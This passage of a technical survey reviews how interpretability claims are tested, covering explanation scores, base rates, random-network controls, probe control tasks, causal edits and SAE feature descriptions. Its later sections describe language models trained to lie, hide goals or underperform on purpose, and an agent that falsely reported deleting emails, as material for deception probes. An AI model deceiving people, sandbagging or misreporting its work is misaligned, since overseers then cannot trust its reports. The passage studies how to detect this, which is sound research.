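The last row of the table covers top-and-random sampling, in which half the inputs come from those that activate the neuron most and the other half are random. Influential studies of GPT-2 neurons and SAE features scored explanations this way. With 25 inputs of each kind, correlation no longer passes the extra-labels test, because most of the extra labels are on inputs outside the sample. For the same reason, 25 random inputs usually fail to show that a description is too general.

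For the description that is true of 2% of inputs, a test with 50 active and 50 inactive texts will produce about half a false prediction on average, which puts precision at about 99% when the true figure is 50%. Weighting the inactive texts by how common they are removes the bias in principle. But 60% of samples will contain no false predictions to weight, so precision will look perfect. In samples with exactly one, the weighted estimate drops to 34%. A reliable estimate requires more cases from the kinds of text where the errors occur.

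Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but it falls sharply if one adds the same constant to all of a neuron's activations, even though this doesn't change which inputs the neuron responds to most. Correlation avoids this flaw because it is cosine similarity after subtracting the averages. F1 and IoU are effectively the same choice because they always rank explanations in the same order. In a second experiment, the researchers used neurons whose function they already knew and checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation did best on average, but many of these neurons were in a network's final layer, and neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

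### Base rates

A unit that serves as a detector raises a similar problem. Suppose a probe is supposed to detect a property that is present in one case per 1,000. It fires on 95% of the cases that have the property and on 5% of those that don't. In 100,000 cases, the numbers are:

| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 4,995 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of cases with and without the property, 95% of the alarms would have been correct. Coverage is therefore 0.95 on the balanced set but 0.02 in use, where nearly all the cases that set off the probe lack the property. Exclusion is 0.95 in both settings, because the probe responds to 95% of the cases that have the property.

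For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% instead of 5%. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes roughly 3,000 cases without the property and no false alarms. A test set with a few hundred such cases can't show it, even if there are no false alarms.

Base rates also affect the labels. In a crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Even a perfect description would score poorly against those labels. The researchers combined several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule, with a prior that the concept is rare, and needed about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. A language model used as the judge could cause the same problem if it makes even occasional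 mistakes on inputs without the concept.

### What one number leaves out

An explanation can do well on one reasonable score and badly on another, so reporting only one can mislead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an explanation that scored 0.9 on "fuzzing", in which a judge decides whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the feature. The same explanation scored 0.43, worse than guessing, on "detection", in which the judge decides whether a text activates the feature at all. It was specific about the kind of word but vague about the context.

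All the scores so far also treat a prediction as a yes or a no, but some explanations predict an amount. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) looked at such claims for a network that judges whether a film review is positive. They used SHAP, a method that scores how much each word contributed to the network's judgment. "Memorable" scored 0.48 in one review, which suggests that words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1. This was true of only 3.1% of those words. Widening the range to −0.01 to 1 raised the figure to 90.4%, but about 71% of all words fall in that range anyway.

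They therefore report two numbers. "Validity" is how often the rule is right, and "sharpness" is roughly the share of all words that the predicted range excludes. The narrow rule has a sharpness of 99.8%, and the wide one 28.6%. Sharpness puts a number on Popper's demand that a theory rule out a lot. Validity alone is not enough, because anyone can raise it by widening the range.

Yes-or-no scores can also overlook the strength of a response. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested how often different scores rated a feature's known correct explanation above a reversed one, using 80 artificial features that each had a high, a medium and a zero level of activation. The paper's own score, which takes the levels into account, did so 42 to 76 percentage points more often than three common kinds of yes-or-no scoring. The artificial features suit that score well, so the margin on real ones may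 be smaller. A yes-or-no score is enough for a claim that doesn't involve strength.

### Control models and the dead salmon

These tests all vary the inputs. Another test keeps the inputs the same and replaces the network with a control model that cannot contain the claimed mechanism, for instance because its weights are random. If the interpretability method still reports the mechanism, its report about the trained network is weak evidence that the mechanism exists there.

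The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

Méloux and colleagues collect reports of similar results in interpretability. Probes can recover linguistic information from randomized networks, SAEs trained on random networks have produced features that appear interpretable, and some methods can match a random network to an algorithm. For their own demonstration, they randomized the weights of BERT, an early language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated with whether a review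 was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can still pick up traces of words such as "awful".

Their remedy is a statistical test. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and records how well the explanation fits, for example as the accuracy of a probe. They then randomize the network B times, apply the same method to each random version, and calculate

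p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The experiments used B = 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p was 1/21, about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single random network matched the trained one, p would rise to 0.095. Someone who tests all 12 layers of BERT and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests, dividing the threshold by 12, would need at least 239 random networks to find anything significant.

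The test removed many findings but not all. On film reviews, probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. This doesn't prove that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and a larger experiment might detect it. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers could still be distinguished from those on random networks, and the difference was much smaller than a comparison with a simple baseline had suggested.

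In the third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The researchers randomized only the later parts of a small language model and kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start. The embeddings alone contained some geographical information, but by the final layers the trained model did better than the randomized versions. This suggests that those layers add geographical information beyond what the embeddings contain.

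The choice of control determines which rival explanation the test can rule out. Randomizing every weight shows whether a result depends on training at all, while randomizing all but the embeddings shows whether it depends on what the later layers learned. Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe is flexible enough to fit any labels.

Méloux and colleagues call a comparison with random networks "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that the available data often fit several incompatible explanations of the same network, and a random control doesn't help to choose between them. A random control also doesn't test whether a description is too broad or too narrow. If no neuron in the random networks responds to pets, both "pets" and "animals" could fit the trained neuron better than they fit any neuron in the controls. The tester would still need a picture of an animal that isn't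 a pet, such as a bear, to tell which description is right.

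## Testing a probe

The usual test of a probe is already two-sided, because it counts both misses and false alarms. Researchers take labeled examples with and without the property, train the probe on some of each, and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the held-out examples shows that a classifier can recover the property from the network's activations, at least on inputs that resemble the training examples.

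Most researchers want to claim that the network itself represents the property, and often that the network relies on it. Held-out accuracy leaves other explanations open. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, with little help from the network. It may be detecting a surface property that accompanies the intended one, such as the length of a text. Or the activations may contain the information without the network using it.

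### Random labels

To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that the network could not have learned for them. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that read each word's part of speech from its activations. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

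selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good when judged by accuracy on the real tags. But the probe with the large hidden layer learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer made the random tags harder to memorize and barely reduced accuracy on the real ones.

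Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

That explanation exposes a weakness of the method, because it means accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real tags. This would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in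 the control task it has a single tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. Low selectivity is therefore a good reason to distrust a probe, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much the network encodes about language.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around what the probe might memorize. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing an activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

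### Surface differences

Random labels can't reveal that a probe is detecting a real difference in the data other than the intended one. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines this problem for probes meant to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Researchers have often tested such probes by comparing texts from before the model's training cutoff with later ones. But texts from different years also differ in topic and style, and earlier work had shown that a classifier with no access to the model could tell them apart. One published probe reached an AUC of 0.698 on texts split by date, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on models trained on one or two copies of some items from a dataset and none of the others, where date could not help.

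The corresponding test is to build the strongest classifier one can from the surface differences between the two sets, and to credit the probe only with what it adds beyond that classifier. Choosing sets that nobody could tell apart from the text alone is better still. Only the developer can achieve this exactly, by assigning items to the sets at random before training. Others can commission a matching set of new questions or use the held-out part of the same corpus, then check the match with the surface classifier.

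Surface differences are hard to correct for afterwards. Braun's protocol subtracts an estimate of what they contribute at each layer. In tests on deliberately contaminated models, that estimate varied across random splits 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution it was meant to correct. Accounting for this variation raised the paper's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reports no verdict. A surface baseline seems more useful for rejecting a probe's result than for estimating what is left of the result after subtracting the baseline.

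### Changing what the activations encode

Causal probing tests whether a network uses a property. Researchers can edit the activations to change the property, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, the language model BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock" in "the boy with the keys ___ the door" because "boy" is singular. If researchers edit the activations to represent the subject as plural and BERT switches to "lock", it probably uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

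The inference is only as good as the edit, which might change the subject's number incompletely or also change the encoded number of "keys". Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score both problems with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. They use the word "selectivity" too, but in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang:

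completeness = 1 − δ(p after the edit, p intended)

selectivity = 1 − δ(q after the edit, q before the edit) / m

Here p is the validation probe's probability distribution for the property the edit targets, and q is the distribution for a property the edit should leave unchanged. For a property with two values, δ is the difference in the probability of one value, and m is the largest possible difference from the starting point.

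Suppose the edit is meant to make "boy" plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.95 to 0.76, the difference is 0.19 out of a possible 0.95, so selectivity is 0.8. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability, and here it is about 0.85. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness reduces its reliability.

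They compared six kinds of edit in BERT, and none was reliable in every layer. Edits that switched a property to its other value were far more reliable than those that tried to remove it. More reliable edits also had larger effects on BERT's output, so an edit that has no effect may be unreliable.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores on newer models, including Llama-3-8B. Its edit needs no probe because it follows the gradient of the model's own output, for example to make "are" more likely than "is". The edit was more reliable than earlier methods. However, an edit that directly targets the verb will change it whether or not the model normally relies on the subject's number, so its success is weak evidence about what the model does without the edit.

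### Ablating one direction

The simplest way to remove a property is to ablate the direction that the probe reads. If w is the unit vector in that direction, the activation h becomes h − (h · w)w. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the network's accuracy after this ablation doesn't establish whether the network needs the property. Researchers often conclude that it does if accuracy falls, and that it doesn't if accuracy stays the same.

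Suppose a network stores a value y twice, so that its activation is (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y equally well from the second coordinate. If the rest of the network reads the first coordinate, the network's accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If it reads the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the network needs y. Neither result shows whether y is necessary, because the ablation didn't remove it.

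Jiang checked this in small networks by training a new probe after each ablation. On a task that involved tracking how deeply brackets were nested, the ablation lowered the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but the new probes read the depth as well as the original ones had. In a pretrained model that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, ablating the probe's direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. But when Jiang removed every direction from which a linear probe could read the answer, the model lost nearly all its accuracy.

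To find all those directions, Jiang ablated one, trained a new probe, ablated its direction, and continued until no linear probe beat chance. Deleting the whole set reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

This procedure belongs to the family of removal methods that did badly in Canby and colleagues' comparison. Jiang's repeated refitting checks in each case whether the removal is complete for linear probes, but nonlinear encodings might survive. The random directions show that the damage doesn't come merely from deleting many directions. They don't check selectivity in Canby and colleagues' sense, because the probe's directions could also have carried other information the network needed. A large drop after a complete removal is better evidence of necessity than a single ablation,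 but it would be stronger with a validation probe for a related property.

### When a probe finds nothing

If a probe does no better than chance, the network may not encode the property, or the test may have been too weak to detect it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out the difference for probes that look for social biases such as gender stereotypes. Published tests mostly use pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", where every text contains a marker of gender and the AUC is close to 1. In realistic text only some fraction α of the inputs contains a marker, and the highest possible AUC is

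AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where s is the distance between the two groups' activations relative to their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUC compares a random text from each group, and the terms cover the cases in which both texts contain a marker, only one does, or neither does. In the last case the probe can only guess. If three texts in ten contain a marker, even an enormous s gives an AUC of just 0.755. The network has not become less biased than it was on the marked pairs.

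Small samples make matters worse. With 50 texts from each group, the AUC of a worthless probe has a standard deviation of about 0.058, so a result of 0.55 is indistinguishable from chance. Hai and Li estimate the smallest detectable share of marked texts as

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

where n is the number of test texts and the z values depend on how many false positives and misses the tester accepts. At the usual 5% false positives and 80% power, they add up to about 2.49. If s is 1, a test with 2,500 texts can then detect the property only if about 10% of texts carry a marker, and reaching 5% takes 10,000 texts. Below the threshold, Hai and Li would have auditors report "underpowered" instead of "unbiased". The formulas assume bell-shaped clusters with equal spreads, but measuring s on marked pairs alone was enough to predict how the AUC fell in six open models.

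### Why lies are hard to label

So far the tester has known the right answer for each example. That is rarely true for deception probes, which should fire when a model is deceiving someone and not when it is honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

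One difficulty is that deceptive behavior can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without planning to fool anyone, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be reacting to the name. To check, a tester has to vary the situation, such as what the user seems to believe, and see whether the behavior adapts.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark counts the denial as dishonest, but the model may have been writing a lying character rather than trying to deceive anyone.

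A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise, although it nearly always dropped the benchmark's characters when they told it to stop role-playing. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere.

Wrong labels in either class distort the test results. If the "deceptive" examples are really role-play, a perfect detector of strategic deception will appear to miss them. If some "honest" examples contain deception that nobody noticed, its correct detections will count as false alarms.

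Smith and colleagues also discuss several ways around the problem. Testers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but they would then label as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down. They could also train models to deceive, but the resulting behavior might be a reflex.

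In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to combine the last two approaches. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and kept only the lies in which the model's reasoning stated the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected how the models did other tasks. For example, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine form. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief in 78% of such cases. For the honest class, the researchers asked similar questions about things the models were not hiding, such as whether they knew the user's age.

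Two activation probes that had done well on models instructed to lie did much worse here. Their median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers not flagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the first probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the second. When a prompt told the original model to hide the user's gender, the first probe was still near chance, but the second scored 0.85. The first apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie, while fine-tuning seems to have caused the second one's decline.

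A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favored it because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity that is hard to avoid. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that someone can already detect in some setting.

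Tests that classify whole models need to include honest models as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three benign decoys in a game about models that hide their abilities, and the auditors flagged all three decoys in the first phase.

### What else a lie detector might be reading

Even with correct labels, a deception probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies lying rather than lying itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which prompt was used, so they also placed the true and the false answer after the same flat-earther prompt.

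Three further tests checked whether a probe detects truth or something else about the answer: how likely it was, whether it matched the character's beliefs, or whether it followed instructions. In the instruction test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. "(13)" is true but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test.

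The table shows AUCs for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. It includes Cooney and colleagues' probe, one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, and one that Cundy and Gleave trained on true and false answers to the same prompts.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
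| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The score of Cundy and Gleave's probe hardly changed when both answers came after the same prompt. When the probe compared a false answer given as instructed with a true answer given against instructions, its AUC was 0.032, which means it nearly always rated the false answer as more truthful. The new probe's perfect score on that second test is unsurprising, because its training data included instructions to answer falsely. Its score of 0.976 on the same-prompt test is more informative.

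A probe can pass all three tests and still be confounded. On Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe had a nearly perfect AUC on each test but an AUC of only 0.171 with the same prompt, so there must be another confounder that nobody has identified.

In the worst case, the intended property and the competing one coincide in all the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the secret bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the labels can't determine which one the probe learns.

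Jayabahu trained a Gemma model with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Its score still shows that the truth was readable where the first probe seemed to find the reverse, so the first probe's score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. In another experiment, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies, but their AUCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986. Testing them on more conversations with allies would not have revealed this difference.

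### Detection at a tolerable false-alarm rate

A probe can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressure such as a broken tool or a limit on searches. They avoided the question of what each agent believed by using a language model to compare the agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. One agent used up its search quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the emails in question.

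Their probe for explicit false claims had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. It detected seven of the deceptive runs (18.9%) at a false-alarm rate of 1%, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. The AUC can be high despite the low detection rates at 1% and 2% because it is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so detection at false-alarm rates below 2% hardly affects it.

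The detection rate is the probe's exclusion. False alarms lower its coverage by an amount that depends on the base rate. In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues count detections per run and false alarms per turn, so the two rates have different units. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a probe with a 2% false alarm rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest 16-turn runs.

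Zhang and colleagues also probed for deception by Gemini models using the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, because Gemini's activations are not public. They fed GLM the transcripts of Gemini's runs, so the probe can't have detected any belief that Gemini did not express in them. The probe may still be a useful monitor, but the natural comparison is with a classifier that reads the transcripts directly.

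Detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

### The same denial, true and false

The best way to rule out a transcript-based explanation is to find two models that give the same answer when only one of them is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this with two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. It removed the reasoning so that the transcripts didn't show which model was lying. The probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUC of 0.995 and detected 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

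Since the denials come from different models, a probe could in principle succeed by telling the models apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared denials within each model, some about its real goal and some about goals it didn't have. A probe that only recognized the model would fail this second comparison, because the model stays the same. The text differs, so a probe that only recognized the topic could pass it, but that probe would fail the first comparison.

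Within models, the results were more mixed. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on them. The earlier failure therefore seems to have been mostly due to the probes, since a probe with more varied training data and access to more layers and tokens could detect the information.

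A simpler method did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. The paired test shows that the activations contain information that the transcript lacks, but the probe may not be the best way to extract it.

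The two clearest failures again raise the problem of labels. One model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to paying customers but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to paying customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal, which would make those denials honest. Someone who attributes the goal to the whole model would count them as lies that the probe missed. von Klinski and colleagues explicitly made a similar choice, counting a flat-earther's answer as a lie if the default assistant would disagree with it.

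Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model that did badly at mathematics may not have believed it had this goal when they asked. They have some evidence, since the probe's AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. Cooney and colleagues had found that their versions of this model reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics problems, but a belief that guides a model while it does mathematics may be inactive when someone asks about its goals. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the probe had failed. If testers can relabel a missed lie as honest, no result counts against the probe, so before they look at the probe's scores, they need to decide how they will establish what the model believes in each context.

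## Testing the description of a dictionary feature

Unlike a probe, a dictionary feature gets its label after training. An SAE can have millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. Each label is a guess based on a handful of texts, and a language model usually checks it too.

### The usual pipeline

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the pipeline:

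1. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly.
2. GPT-4o-mini read these texts and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
3. A separate GPT-4o-mini read the description and predicted which of 100 test texts would activate the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths, and the other half were random texts that did not.

The score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains that SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, also scores descriptions this way.

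Every step can let through an over-general description. In step 1, the describer gets only positive examples. If all 15 texts mention a weekday, then the descriptions "days of the week", "dates" and "expressions of time" all fit, and nothing in the texts counts against the broadest. In step 2, qualifications get lost because the description has to be short. McCann found that 70 of the 722 hand-labeled features came with a note from the researcher, and 39 of those notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". A pipeline that keeps only the label discards the notes.

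Step 3 is meant to catch this mistake but often misses it, because random texts rarely fit the description. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "2000 and 2001". A few random texts will hardly ever include "2001", so the description almost always gets a perfect score, even though half of what it predicts is wrong.

Including the strongly activating texts also raises the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on SAEs, recomputed its scores using only random fragments of text, and they were significantly lower. SAE features still scored better than the baselines.

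Researchers have tried to fix each step. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the describer saw weaker activations as well as the strongest ones, which helps against descriptions that are too narrow. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents on which the feature is inactive, which could help against descriptions that are too broad. But the describer sees only ten documents, and an inactive document rules out a broad description only if it happens to match that description.

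*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and looks for near misses to refute them. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose competing descriptions, test them on specially designed prompts, and revise them. This produced better descriptions than a single attempt. The final description should be scored on texts the agent has not used, because the agent has already fitted it to the others.

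### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

The first large test in both directions was of descriptions of neurons, before SAEs became common. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. Only about 1,700 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random.

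For the exclusion test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and wrote a sentence using each one. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found that more than 95% were valid, and removed the rest. For the coverage test, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those passages fitted the description.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so the neurons did not activate on about a third of the cases that fitted their descriptions, and half of the cases that did activate them fitted no part of the description. One neuron, described as activating on reflexive pronouns, activated on "They blamed themselves for the failure" but not on "She prepared herself for the interview". It also activated in a sentence about a doorknob. The descriptions were still far better than chance, with an F1 of 0.56 for the neurons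 they described and zero for randomly chosen neurons.

Any activation above zero counted as firing, so the recall figure includes weak activations that GPT-4 may never have been shown. A stricter cutoff might have raised recall, but it could only have lowered precision, because the neurons would have counted as firing on fewer of the sentences. The exclusion result is therefore the more lenient of the two.

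Among these 300 neurons, GPT-4's original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. All the descriptions came from the top 0.6%, so this correlation is weak evidence of how useful the score is for the rest. But even a very high score did not rule out either kind of error.

Most of the performance of combined neurons seems to come from the probe that reads them. A probe on 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached an F1 of 0.73, while a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

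Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggest. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from a prompt about another year into the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should change the model's answer. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects. Other neurons may have carried the same information, so this result is stronger evidence against the claim that a neuron controls the answer than against the claim that it responds to years.

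### Feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues left the description out of their test so that they could attribute a failure to the feature itself. For each feature, they searched two million tokens of text and took 15 short passages that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. If the passages mention watermelons, for example, the new texts might include one about a watermelon-eating contest. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate the feature.

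They had tried giving the generator an automatic description as well, but its texts then activated the features less often. After reading some of them, they concluded that the descriptions were sometimes too general. This evidence is informal, but it points directly to the weakness of step 2.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Most features did well. But among the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, whose descriptions would easily have passed the usual test, 82 (6.1%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. Across all the features evaluated, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

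Each sensitivity score is rough because it comes from only ten texts. If the texts were independent, a feature that fires on 80% of such texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82 scores in that range. The same feature would score 0.2 or less less than 0.01% of the time, so chance can't easily explain the 23 scores that low.

The obvious objection is that the generator may have written poor imitations. To check this, annotators judged 102 texts against a feature's real activating examples without knowing where each text came from:

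| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for this feature, which did not fire | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one "unrelated" |
| Real text that activated the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The generated texts were nearly as convincing as the real ones. The check is small, and at least one annotator was an author, though the blinding reduces that concern. A more basic limit is that people may overlook what the feature responds to. For example, if it fires on watermelons only in recipes written in a certain style, annotators could miss the difference, and the description "watermelons" would still be too general.

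Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Among 29 SAEs for the same layer, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The trend persisted after controlling for how often the features fired. It also appeared in seven SAE designs on two models, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

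These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues kept only features that fired at least 15 times in the two million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their own passages after the researchers trimmed the passages to about 20 tokens. The first requirement removes rare features. The second prevents a feature from failing merely because the short text lacks context, but it also removes features that depend on longer contexts. Together, they excluded 51% of features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. If the simpler features that remain are also more sensitive, the true decline could be steeper than the measured one.

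Sensitivity alone is as one-sided as the test it was meant to correct. All the new texts imitate known activating examples, so testing on them can't show what else activates the feature. A feature that fires on every token has a sensitivity of 1. So does a feature that fires on watermelons and, a little more weakly, on tax forms, if the examples show only watermelons. To find the tax forms, a tester has to sample the feature's activations on ordinary text, at every strength, and check how many fit the description.

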